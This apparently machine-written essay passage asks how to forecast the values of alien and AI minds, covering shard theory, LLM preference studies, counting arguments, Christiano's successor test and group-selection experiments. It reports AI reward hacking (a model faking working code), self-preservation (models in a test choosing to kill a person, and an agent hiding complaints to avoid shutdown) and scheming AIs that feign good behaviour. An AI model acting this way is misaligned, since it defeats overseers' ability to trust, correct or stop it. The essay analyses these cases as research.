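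Quintin Pope, a proponent of shard theory, gives the objection about evolution in more detail in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Selection acts on the genome, which corresponds to the code that sets up an AI's training, whereas gradient descent acts on the weights, which correspond to the connections in a brain. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, assuming two updates a second, while selection adjusts the genome once.

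On this view, early humans and modern humans are two separate training runs, not one human trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. A modern child eats ice cream, an inborn reward circuit responds, and she learns to want more. Pope concludes that developers can keep an AI from learning bad behavior in the same way by not rewarding bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because the programs that score an AI's actions are often learned themselves, and nobody knows exactly what they reward.

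Given that admission, part of the analogy still holds. An adult hunter who had never seen ice cream would presumably enjoy her first spoonful, because selection had already given her a tongue that responds to sugar in any food. The learned scorer plays the tongue's role for the AI. If it scores some new kind of bad answer highly, the training program will reward that answer even though nobody decided it should. By the ice-cream argument, then, we should expect trouble mainly where automatic scorers judge answers unlike any that people have rated.

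Pope argues that AI minds are close to human minds because AI and the brain learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction with a smaller amount of reward, and because AI learns mainly from human writing. Developers can instil a tendency more easily when they have many examples of it. Plenty of texts describe people helping each other, but practically none describe someone whose only aim is to copy a strawberry cell by cell, a task Yudkowsky uses to show how hard it is to direct an AI.

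In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from text with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the help from human text to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their spelling, which improves the monkeys' chances enormously but still leaves them hopeless. The comparison assumes that text training is close to random typing, which Pope denies.

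Soares illustrates what might go wrong with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where an AI that learned to predict text fills galaxies with puppets that act out exaggerated versions of human behaviour for no audience. Pope doubts that training to predict makes a model want to predict, just as water runs downhill but doesn't dig out lake beds in order to sink further. When Pope wrote, models that were told they could influence their future training data chose texts according to the character the prompt had given them, not simply by how predictable the texts were. This is some evidence against Soares's scenario, at least for models of that time.

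Today's AI is probably closer to us than an alien would be on some values and further away on others. An evolved alien is more likely to dread injury or have strong feelings about its young. A language model is far more likely to recognise a broken promise or see why a joke at a funeral hurts, because it has read about both, though it may not care about the hurt it recognises. Models may also become less like us as developers rely more on reinforcement, because this training favours whatever scores well, whether or not a human writer would have done it.

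### Preferences without drives

Heylighen thinks the question is misplaced, because language models have no values of their own to compare. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. Natural selection has given animals a drive to do this, and things are good or bad for an animal depending on whether they help or threaten that rebuilding. A language model has nothing to rebuild. If the power fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff have to restore the electricity. Heylighen holds that a model's only preferences are ones it acquired from human writing and ratings. Developers select models for usefulness, so he expects the models to be submissive and sees no reason why they would want to dominate anyone.

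Heylighen imagines asking a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Even if the model had the information to turn flesh into paperclips, he says, it would never propose this, because it generates each step as a plausible continuation and nothing in human writing makes that step plausible. The argument works fairly well for a model that has only been trained to predict text, although crime novels and propaganda do make some terrible steps plausible.

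It works less well for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because reinforcement can make an implausible step common if it scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, regularly cheated on coding tasks. Programmers seldom publish code meant only to look as if it works, so the model probably didn't learn to cheat from imitation alone. More likely, training rewarded cheating because the scorer couldn't tell fake code from working code.

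A tendency to keep going may not require a body either. Suppose developers train agents to run an online shop for a simulated year and score them on the final profit. A simulated manager shuts down any agent that draws too many complaints. Agents that avoid shutdown, perhaps by hiding complaints, earn more, so training makes their behaviour more common. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution, which is consistent with this result. The agent may not care about its survival as an animal does, but the manager would still have trouble switching it off.

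Real models have done something similar in tests. In one scenario that Anthropic constructed, which Yudkowsky and Soares include in their list, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. The models might have copied this from stories, worked out that they couldn't finish a task after a shutdown, or learned it through reinforcement. Whatever the cause, the result counts against any forecast that models without bodies will never act to preserve themselves.

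Competition might also produce the drives that Heylighen thinks are missing. *The Selfish Machine* describes it as plausible that evolved aliens would share human vices such as a hunger for power, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. Optimists reply that AI has no such history, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warns that selection among competing AIs could favour selfish ones. For example, if companies retire the chatbots that users don't miss, the ones that remain will be those people find hard to give up. Some will be very useful, but others may remain because they are good at making people dependent on them.

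### What models say they prefer

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the two outcomes in reverse order, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

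They then checked for cycles, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted these to the answers with the formula

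P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that some of the values are disturbing, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

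The low rate of cycles is impressive, but it shows only that the answers form a consistent ranking. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would also produce no cycles, and we wouldn't conclude that it valued the options it chose.

Later studies found less consistency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the choices. Someone who prefers a parrot to $50 should also prefer it to $40, and a coherent set of values should pass many such checks. Even the most capable models were significantly incoherent, and coherence didn't appear to increase with capability. Models were more coherent when they could reason before answering, as people might be.

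A model's answers also depend on wording and context. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave models moral scenarios in many phrasings and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's measured preferences change with the context in which people use it. Heylighen expected this, since he thinks a model answers from whichever human values the conversation evokes.

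*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people, using 150,000 queries to models and 95,000 pieces of human data, some of it from the World Values Survey. A model's answers varied when researchers repeated a question, so they treated its values as a range of likely answers. Advanced models nevertheless clustered around a narrow, idealised set of values. This fits the idea that their values came from people, but people disagree with one another far more than the models do. Perhaps the models give the answers that raters prefer, much as job applicants tend to describe themselves as hard-working.

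These studies count against a popular kind of imagined mind, such as Bostrom's sand-counter. Bostrom expected it to be easier to make than a mind with human values, but the models companies have built express opinions about pets, property and politics. However, people wrote all the survey options, so the surveys would have missed a strong preference for something nobody had thought to list. The surveys also recorded what models said, which can differ greatly from what they do, just as some philosophers condemn eating meat but still eat it.

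### Does training carry over to new situations?

Soares's ice-cream argument implies that training will often leave a habit that fits the training cases but fails elsewhere. The lending example from Barnett and colleagues suggests instead that the lesson should usually carry over to new cases.

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people put chatbots in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone has caught one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendly manner is weak evidence of what it wants, because developers trained it to act that way and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. But nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies, so her kindness is better evidence of what she wants than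 a chatbot's is.

An experiment could better distinguish the two predictions. Suppose researchers write fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. They train one copy of the model on similar dilemmas, and another only to advise people who face ethical problems.

If the first copy improved only on the test, its training would have left something like the beaver's response to running water. If the second copy also stopped misbehaving, shallow habits alone would not easily explain it, because giving advice is very different from resisting temptation. We still couldn't infer from good behaviour in a few fictional cases what either copy would do with real power.

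### The character and the actor

Training in giving advice might carry over if it changed what sort of character the model plays. The AI researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah have proposed such an account, the persona selection model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it this way: training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. People can then think about the assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly the terms they use for a person.

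If this is correct, a forecaster should pay attention to what a trained behaviour suggests about character. Rewarding a model for cheating on a coding test might select a character who cheats in general, while rewarding it for patient advice might select one who also behaves decently in other situations. The copy that learned to give advice should then do well on the fictional dilemmas too. If it doesn't, its training probably taught the character a rule without changing who it is.

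The rival account, known as the Shoggoth view after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is that the network itself is an agent that only plays the part of the assistant. Its own goals might be nothing like the assistant's. An audience can't tell from a performance whether the actor playing a devoted nurse cares about the sick. Similarly, surveys of a model's preferences may record only the preferences of the assistant it plays.

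People often call such a hidden agent alien, but Pierucci and colleagues show that writers use the word to mean several things. Some mean that an AI has an unfamiliar origin and an uneven mix of abilities. Others mean that its goals differ from ours, even if they are easy to describe, as the sand-counter's are. The word can also refer to ideas that humans were unlikely to come up with but can understand once they hear them.

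Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that a model might use a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept, which they call a xeno-representation. Part of their argument is mathematical. If a network had only 100 internal states, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to sort those states into two groups. With infinitely many states, the ways of sorting them outnumber all possible finite descriptions. This shows that distinctions without a description could exist, but it doesn't show whether trained models use any, which they treat as a question for experiments.

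An alien concept could matter even in a model with a familiar goal. Suppose a hospital's AI aims to relieve pain, and its internal category for pain matches ours in every case people have written about but differs for a few very unusual patients. It would answer every survey as a kind doctor would, but it would ignore one of those patients. Researchers might still find the category by altering it inside the network and watching which treatments changed, even if nobody had a word for it.

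## Turn possible minds into probabilities and decisions

A list of imagined minds gives a probability only after the forecaster chooses how to weight them. Suppose someone asks how likely the next strange mind people meet is to help them when it gains nothing by doing so. Of the minds imagined so far, the band-dweller might help, but the egg-scatterer, the sand-layer, the ant-person and the sand-counting machine probably wouldn't. Weighting them equally gives 20%, but that figure is arbitrary, because adding a second machine that counts the sand on a different beach would lower it to 17% without anyone learning anything about the world. Many arguments about the odds are therefore arguments about the weighting.

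### A nest with forty-one stones

The best-known attempt to base a forecast on the sheer number of possible values is in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Its fifth chapter opens with birds who disagree about whether nests with thirteen stones are correct. Johnson (2026) explains in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* that the birds don't think about prime numbers. Two, three, five, seven and eleven just feel right to them, much as "2 + 2 = 4" feels right to us, and they see a nest with the wrong number as a moral tragedy. Yudkowsky's similar 2008 story, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, is about a species that cares more about heaps of pebbles than about anything else and can't say what makes a heap correct.

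After the parable in their book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that most alien species would not fill their homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other ways to be. They call this "an easy call", like predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose. They then say that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would similarly not choose a future full of happy, free people. A reader quotes this conclusion in *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread*, a LessWrong discussion named after the book's initials.

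The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the parable as a six-page lesson, but some critics would have preferred evidence. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables and analogies, and Johnson points out that a storyteller can make a story prove almost anything. The parable does show how a value can feel like a plain fact to those who hold it, but it can't show how common any value is. Even humans might gather the stones, since Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that at least one reader will probably bring forty-one stones indoors to prove a point.

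The argument behind the bird example is that a mind could value an enormous number of things, and human values are a tiny part of them, so a mind we know little about probably won't share ours. That conclusion follows only if the possibilities are roughly equally likely, or at least if nothing strongly favours human values.

### Possible but not equally likely

The reader who quoted the passage thought its argument proved too much. Another called it the "random potshot" fallacy because it treats making a mind as picking one at random from all possible minds. Animals' interest in food shows the mistake. Food is one of countless things a mind could care about, yet nearly every animal wants it because those that didn't left no descendants. Someone who only counted possible values would have thought an interest in food as unlikely as an interest in prime numbers.

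*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a narrower argument of the same kind, taken from Carlsmith, about schemers. These are AIs that behave well during training only so that they can gain power later. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal might scheme, while an honestly well-behaved AI needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers and we should expect training to produce one.

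They reply with a parody about arithmetic. A network is trained on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems (counting numbers like 0007), with 19,999 possible answers. A rule that gets all 992 examples right can still give any answer to the rest, so nearly all such rules are useless. One picked at random would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. The counting argument implies that the network should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

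Networks can represent the useless rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks lay close to the good one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training had passed a great many bad networks on the way to the good one.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely. In other cases, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses the old puzzle of a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer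 than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Three methods each treat their own possibilities as equally likely, but the answer is 1/3 if we choose both ends at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the area inside the circle.

Goals are harder to divide up than chords. If the options are "kind" and "not kind", indifference gives kindness a probability of 1/2. If the options are kindness and every object that a mind might want to collect, indifference gives kindness a probability of almost zero.

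The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a separate slot inside it that held its goal and drove its behaviour, we might spread our probability evenly over the goals the slot could contain. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained AIs have such a slot. They imagine a hospital program that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the one it scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through vastly more plans, they think it would probably find one that exploits errors in its scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room for ever and never operate, rather than one that blackmails the hospital into cancelling surgery. This is plausible for that design, though an AI trained to carry out long projects might work differently. Belrose later described this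 argument as a fallback that is unnecessary for anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference.

### Wide targets and good aim

The counting argument still has some force for people who don't know how a process works. One respondent to the essay asked what people should have expected before anyone tested whether networks could handle new problems. Knowing the puzzle about chords would not have justified feeling safe. It was sensible to take the risk of failure seriously until experiments showed otherwise. Experiments on the goals of very powerful AIs are much less complete than those on addition.

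Yudkowsky and Soares also have a second premise. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that developers' present methods are too crude to hit it. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* separates these two points in discussing how society might reach a nearly ideal future. Society might do so because many different futures are nearly ideal, or because it homes in on one of the few that are.

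A small formula shows how much each point matters. Let *a* be the chance that the process steers a mind to the target, and let *t* be the chance of landing there anyway when it doesn't. The chance of a hit is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*.

If nobody is steering, *a* is zero, and reducing *t* from one in a thousand to one in a million makes a hit a thousand times less likely. If *a* is 0.5, the chance of a hit stays at about 50% after the same change. Similarly, most letters in Britain reach the right address despite tens of millions of wrong ones, because postal workers direct them there.

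The two halves of the book's conclusion therefore need different support. Nobody steers aliens towards valuing prime numbers of stones, and no known selection pressure does either, so counting the possible minds is a good enough reason to predict that few species would value them. But developers do try to make AIs that care about people, so the prediction about AI depends on how well they succeed, and the example of the birds gives no evidence about that.

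Near misses complicate this. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned a goal close to the intended one, rather than one of the countless goals unrelated to the game. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a near miss can still be fatal, because an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time needn't be 95% nice. They may be right, but counting possible goals doesn't support their claim, which is about the consequences of a particular kind of failure.

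### Weighting by influence

Even someone who knew how often each kind of mind occurs would have to decide how much weight to give each kind. Suppose 30% of civilisations expand into space, and each of these uses ten times as much matter and energy as a civilisation that stays at home. Out of a hundred civilisations, the 30 that expand use 300 units and the other 70 use 70, so the expanders use 300/370, or about 81%, of the total.

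Suppose also that 20% of the expanders are kind, compared with 60% of those that stay at home. The right figure for kindness then depends on the question. Of all civilisations, 48% are kind, but kind civilisations control only 28% of the resources. Only expanders could visit Earth, so the chance that a visiting civilisation is kind is 20%.

| Share that expand | Resources of each expander, compared with a stay-at-home | Expanders' share of resources | Kind civilisations' share of resources |
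|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 46% | 42% |
| 30% | 10 times | 81% | 28% |
| 30% | 100 times | 98% | 21% |
| 5% | 10 times | 34% | 46% |

The choice of weighting also affects Oesterheld's plan to promote values that many distant agents share, because a value held by most species could still be rare among the powerful ones.

### Would the winners be alike?

Maxime Riché, who has written a series of forum posts on alien civilisations, weights civilisations by influence and argues that those that matter most are probably more alike than people think. He considers only those that spread through space, and weights each by the resources it will take. Within each, he looks at the few individuals who shape what it becomes. He defines them as the smallest group whose traits would give us 80% of the predictive power we'd get from knowing everyone's traits. On Earth, they might be the ten most influential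 people in AI, or the ten thousand most influential if power is more spread out.

He thinks these shapers will have won a series of races in which the winner takes most of the prize. The first is between kinds of chemistry. Some kinds of life may produce space-faring civilisations many orders of magnitude faster than others, so the fastest, probably life based on carbon and water, would claim most of the universe before the rest got started. The second is between planets. A small planet cools quickly and loses its air, while a very large one may have an atmosphere too thick for light and gravity too strong for big animals. The third is between species on the same planet, where the first to become clever enough takes over and leaves no room for another.

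The later races take place within that species. Regions with good farmland and easy trade get ahead first, then countries with a lot of economic freedom, then companies that learn to sell digital products on a huge scale. Finally, individuals compete to influence the first superintelligent machines. Riché guesses that the winners will be clever, rich and good at working with others, and that many will want power or status.

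Riché adds some pressures that might make separate civilisations alike. Any large project attracts people who take the benefits without doing the work, so societies may come to punish them. Anyone who delegates a task wants an honest agent. Disasters may also destroy some civilisations, especially those that don't cooperate well enough to avoid nuclear war or engineered disease, but he thinks this matters much less than the races.

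He then presumes that humanity is typical, an assumption often called the mediocrity principle. We know very little about how the traits of a civilisation's founders affect what it does over billions of years, so we should expect our own civilisation to produce roughly as much value per unit of resources as others would, unless we have strong evidence that humans are unusual.

How many possible kinds of shaper the races remove depends on how strong the races are. Riché thinks a weaker race might remove a quarter, half or three quarters of the competitors. If each of the seven races independently removed a quarter of the possible kinds, 13% would remain, and if each removed three quarters, about one in 16,000 would. He doesn't estimate the strength of any particular race, so we can't choose between these estimates.

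The survivors of these races could also have very similar instrumental values and very different terminal ones, because people who win influence over an AI company need intelligence and allies whether they want to end disease or be worshipped. The races for countries and companies are taken directly from human history, which is a single example. Another forum writer, who wanted to use economic history to model alien civilisations, conceded that people can barely agree on why the industrial revolution happened.

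The presumption that humanity is typical has a deeper problem. If a good future is one that people would approve of after careful thought, the standard comes from humans, so humanity's civilisation can't be treated as a random draw from all civilisations. Humanity could be average in other respects without being average at meeting that standard. Riché writes for people with an impartial standard, such as the total amount of happiness, which helps to some extent because an ordinary alien species might produce as much happiness as we would. But impartial standards can also differ between species, and the birds' standard would presumably be about nests.

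### Handing over the keys

If other evolved minds would do about as well as we would, it might be reasonable to let some of them take our place. In 2018 Christiano asked which AIs people could accept as successors even if they weren't trying to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If getting an AI that does what people want is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more.

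Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, as we are for our children, whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks AIs could just as easily resemble companies. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads across the galaxies in pursuit of profit, or of some strange goal derived from it.

A simulated civilisation might do better. In Christiano's thought experiment, people simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Christiano calls this "completely insane" as a practical plan. But if every civilisation did the same, they would only be exchanging worlds, which seems much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

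Ruthless civilisations would spoil this by keeping their own planet and accepting someone else's as well. The simulators would therefore test each civilisation and release only those that would make the same offer to others. If only one in ten would, the simulators would have to run about ten times as many simulations. Christiano thinks that even people who care only about the effects of their own actions have a reason to take part, because they might be in such a simulation themselves, being tested for kindness.

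One reader pointed out that a generous simulated civilisation might hand the world to a ruthless one, so it must check its successors as carefully as its creators checked it, and they must check theirs. A civilisation inside a computer also has less computing power than its creators, so it could only simulate something smaller still. To avoid passing control to ever smaller civilisations, each would have to predict what the next would do without simulating it fully. The reader thought such predictions might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that the simulators could test the same people under many conditions, show them faked results of their own experiments, and ask some of them to explain how their society makes decisions.

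Whether the handover is worthwhile depends heavily on the test's accuracy. Suppose one civilisation in ten is nice, a nice successor is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, and the test passes 95% of the nice ones. If it also passes 5% of the rest, then out of a thousand civilisations it passes 95 nice ones and 45 others. A civilisation that passes is then worth 0.68 on average, below Christiano's bar of 0.9. If the test passes only 1% of the rest, the average rises to 0.91 and the handover is just worthwhile.

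Another reader objected that anyone who would trust such a civilisation must expect it to share many human values, which would make it aligned. The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano uses "aligned" only for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, since it would leave people free to change their minds.

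### Soares's odds

Soares ranks a wider range of futures by value. He puts first a future that humans shape with the help of a superintelligent AI that shares their aims. Next come futures shaped by humans without superintelligence, then by a randomly chosen alien species, and last by a misaligned AI. He suspects that the value drops by a large factor at each step but doesn't give a number. The misaligned AI's future would be worth an eighth of the best one if each step halved the value, or a thousandth if each step divided it by ten.

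He does give odds for a scenario in which humans never build superintelligence, though he doesn't believe they would hold back. He gives them a 20% chance of keeping their part of the universe, 50% of losing it to aliens, and 30% of losing it to an AI that aliens built by mistake. Combined with his guesses about what each owner would do, these odds give the following results:

| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
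|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia (at least 95% of the possible value) | 1 | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 5 | 15% |
| "Pretty good" | 7 | 21% |
| "Meh", with conscious beings | 5 | 15% |
| "Meh", without conscious beings | 14 | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1 | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 | about 0% |

Soares says the numbers are rough and unstable, and offers them because words like "unlikely" would be even less informative. The largest entry depends heavily on his views on consciousness. He suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolution and that many clever aliens would lack it. If his understanding of consciousness contains no huge mistake, he puts the odds that many advanced species are conscious between 1:2 and 1:3. But he thinks there is about a one in four chance that he has made such a mistake, so the overall chance that many are conscious could be as low as 19% or as high as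 50%, depending on what would be true if he were mistaken.

Soares is more pessimistic about AI. He thinks it is about 90% likely that if somebody produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He also expects evolved aliens to share more of our concerns than AIs would. Shared concerns aren't always an advantage, since a species that cares about suffering might want to cause it. Soares expects conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst of the futures shaped by aliens or misaligned AIs, but he guesses that shared concerns do more good than harm.

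### A better opinion of AI

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, disagrees with ranking AI at the bottom. He thinks people often do this because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI will have alien or "random" preferences unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort. Partly because of a Twitter poll he ran, he thinks this stereotype largely explains why many effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can) expect almost nothing of value from unaligned AI.

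Where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false, and a Twitter poll is weak evidence even of where it came from. But the objection to counting arguments supports Barnett here, because "random" assumes a weighting over possible minds, and few people who use the word have defended that weighting. The models companies have trained so far express quite ordinary preferences about pets and politics.

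Christiano distinguishes between deserving moral concern and wanting good things, which makes Barnett's case harder to make. An AI might have a rich inner life but use every star it reached for something worthless, and how it used the stars would matter far more than its own experiences. One critic of Barnett similarly expected that most beings in the far future would not be by-products of economic production, so it would matter a great deal which beings the AI wanted to create. The same critic admitted that none of these points made a clear and strong case against unaligned AI.

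In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they hold broad cosmopolitan values and consider it a tragedy that AIs wouldn't fulfil them. They rank AI low for that reason, not because they refuse to count its interests, so their disagreement with Barnett is largely about what such AIs would do.

### If humanity left its share unclaimed

The value of other civilisations also affects how much would be lost if humanity died out. Riché estimates that if no civilisation from Earth ever spread through space, others would eventually take at least 84% of the resources that ours would have used. The estimate assumes that when we make a choice, any exact copies of us elsewhere make it too. A universe with more civilisations probably contains more copies of us, so it counts for more in the calculation.

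Let *f* be the share of resources that others would take and *v* the value they would produce from each unit, compared with humanity. Extinction then loses a fraction 1 − *fv* of the value that humanity would have produced. The table gives this loss for Riché's presumption that *v* is 1 and for Soares's ranking, which puts aliens two steps below the best human future.

| Value of others, compared with humanity | Loss if they take 84% | Loss if they take 50% |
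|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16% | 50% |
| A quarter (each step halves the value) | 79% | 88% |
| A hundredth (each step divides it by ten) | 99% | 99.5% |

If others are as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth only about a sixth of what it would be in an empty universe. If they are worth a hundredth as much, their arrival makes almost no difference to that value. Soares also expects more stellar fuel to go to waste. He thinks the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, and says that if they were 500 million light-years away, our extinction would waste all the stellar fuel within that distance. These figures leave out the people alive today, whose deaths would be a disaster even if excellent aliens took over every star.

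Riché thinks his argument reduces the value of preventing extinction but not the value of aligning AI, because a misaligned AI would take the resources itself and keep other civilisations out. If other civilisations are as good as ours, as he presumes, extinction would lose 16% of the value of humanity's future. If a misaligned AI's future were worth nothing, a takeover would lose 100%, so avoiding a 1% risk of takeover would preserve about six times as much as avoiding a 1% risk of extinction. But if its future were worth 90% of humanity's, as someone more optimistic than Soares might believe, a takeover would lose only 10%, and avoiding the same risk of extinction would preserve more.

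Christiano's bar for a good successor also rises. He set it by comparing the successor with a 10% risk of extinction, and the calculation above treated extinction as worth nothing, which put the bar at 0.9. If other civilisations would take 84% of our share and use it as well as we would, extinction is worth 0.84 and accepting the risk is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.84, or 0.984. The simulated civilisation that passed the stricter test was worth 0.91, so on these numbers people should keep control rather than hand it over.

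## Recognise the errors that imagination makes

Any estimate of how likely another species is to be kind, or to make a good successor, depends on how someone imagines a mind that nobody has met. Psychologists have studied how people imagine such minds by asking them to invent animals.

### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to draw and describe an animal from a planet elsewhere in the galaxy. They could have drawn any form, but most drew a creature with matching left and right sides, limbs, and sense organs such as eyes. When Ward told students that the animal had feathers, they were more likely to add wings and a beak.

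Someone inventing an animal usually starts with a known one and changes parts of it. Shen and Gil (2023) argue in *How to Build a Hybrid* that people also follow patterns when they invent hybrids such as mermaids, which don't come from any single animal. The five patterns they propose are based on properties such as parts, symmetry and orientation.

In another experiment, people gave an extraterrestrial a more human body if the researchers described it as intelligent or emotionally complex, or said it had opposable thumbs. This matters because almost everyone who reasons about alternative minds starts by assuming intelligence. The experiments measured bodies, so they don't prove that people also give imagined minds human values, but that mistake would be harder to notice than a human body.

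Examples also affect what people invent. Researchers showed 140 children and 60 adults different numbers of made-up animals, all with antennae, four legs and a tail, and then asked them to invent new ones. The more examples the children saw, the more often they drew antennae. Older children and adults were more original after seeing fewer examples. A forecaster should therefore write down the conditions a species lives in, and what follows from them, before reading about anyone else's aliens. The forecaster can then spot borrowed traits in the finished argument, because none of the stated conditions would produce them.

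### What the beetles did

Before the mid-1960s, several biologists, the best known being the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators have fewer young than they could, to avoid using up their prey. As *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains, they reasoned that groups that strip their food supply die out and groups whose members hold back survive, so restraint should spread. But a fox who breeds freely among restrained neighbours can feed her extra cubs on the rabbits they left.

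*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a simulation that shows how hard this problem is to overcome. Groups of pure altruists are twice as fit as selfish groups, and altruism reduces an individual's fitness by only 3%. Both types persist in groups of 25, but only selfish individuals remain if the groups have 50 members or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason why nature would produce it. He named this mistake in the title of a later post, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008).

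Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, tested how selection between groups affects flour beetles. Every 37 days he founded new populations from those with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. After nine rounds, the lines selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

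Yudkowsky reports that the beetles in the small lines evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Wade doesn't report any preference for female larvae, and he found that adults in the small lines ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate, on average, than adults in the control populations. But the small populations differed significantly from each other in five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some developed more slowly, and some laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that there are many ways for a population to be small. Goldsby and colleagues also write that cannibalism was higher when small groups founded the next generation, which fits some of these populations better than it fits their average.

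Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because someone who expected only restraint would have missed the cannibalism and the slow development. But some of the beetles did lay fewer eggs, which is close to what Wynne-Edwards expected, though presumably they didn't do it for anyone's sake. The experiment is a reason not to predict any single outcome confidently, whether pleasant or gruesome.

Vague words can hide the difference between these outcomes. Sinervo writes that Wade altered the beetles' "self-limiting capabilities". That phrase covers both a beetle that lays fewer eggs and one that eats its neighbour's young, but most readers will probably picture the first. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader correctly objects to Yudkowsky that cannibalism also keeps a group small, so selection between groups did work. But someone who wants to know how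 these beetles treat larvae needs to know how the groups stayed small.

Restraint can even evolve without selection between groups. Burying beetles lay more eggs than they need and kill the spare larvae. Rebar (2022), in *Experimental evolution of a more restrained clutch size*, describes populations from which researchers removed the parents before the eggs hatched, so the parents could not kill the spare larvae. After more than 20 generations, females from these populations laid fewer eggs on a small carcass than females from populations where the parents stayed. Selection between groups can also have no effect, as *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports after six rounds of selecting for larger or smaller populations.

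A forecaster can guard against wishful choices by listing several ways to reach the same result before judging any of them. The list should include some that would be unpleasant to watch and some that would be dull.

### Humans in funny suits

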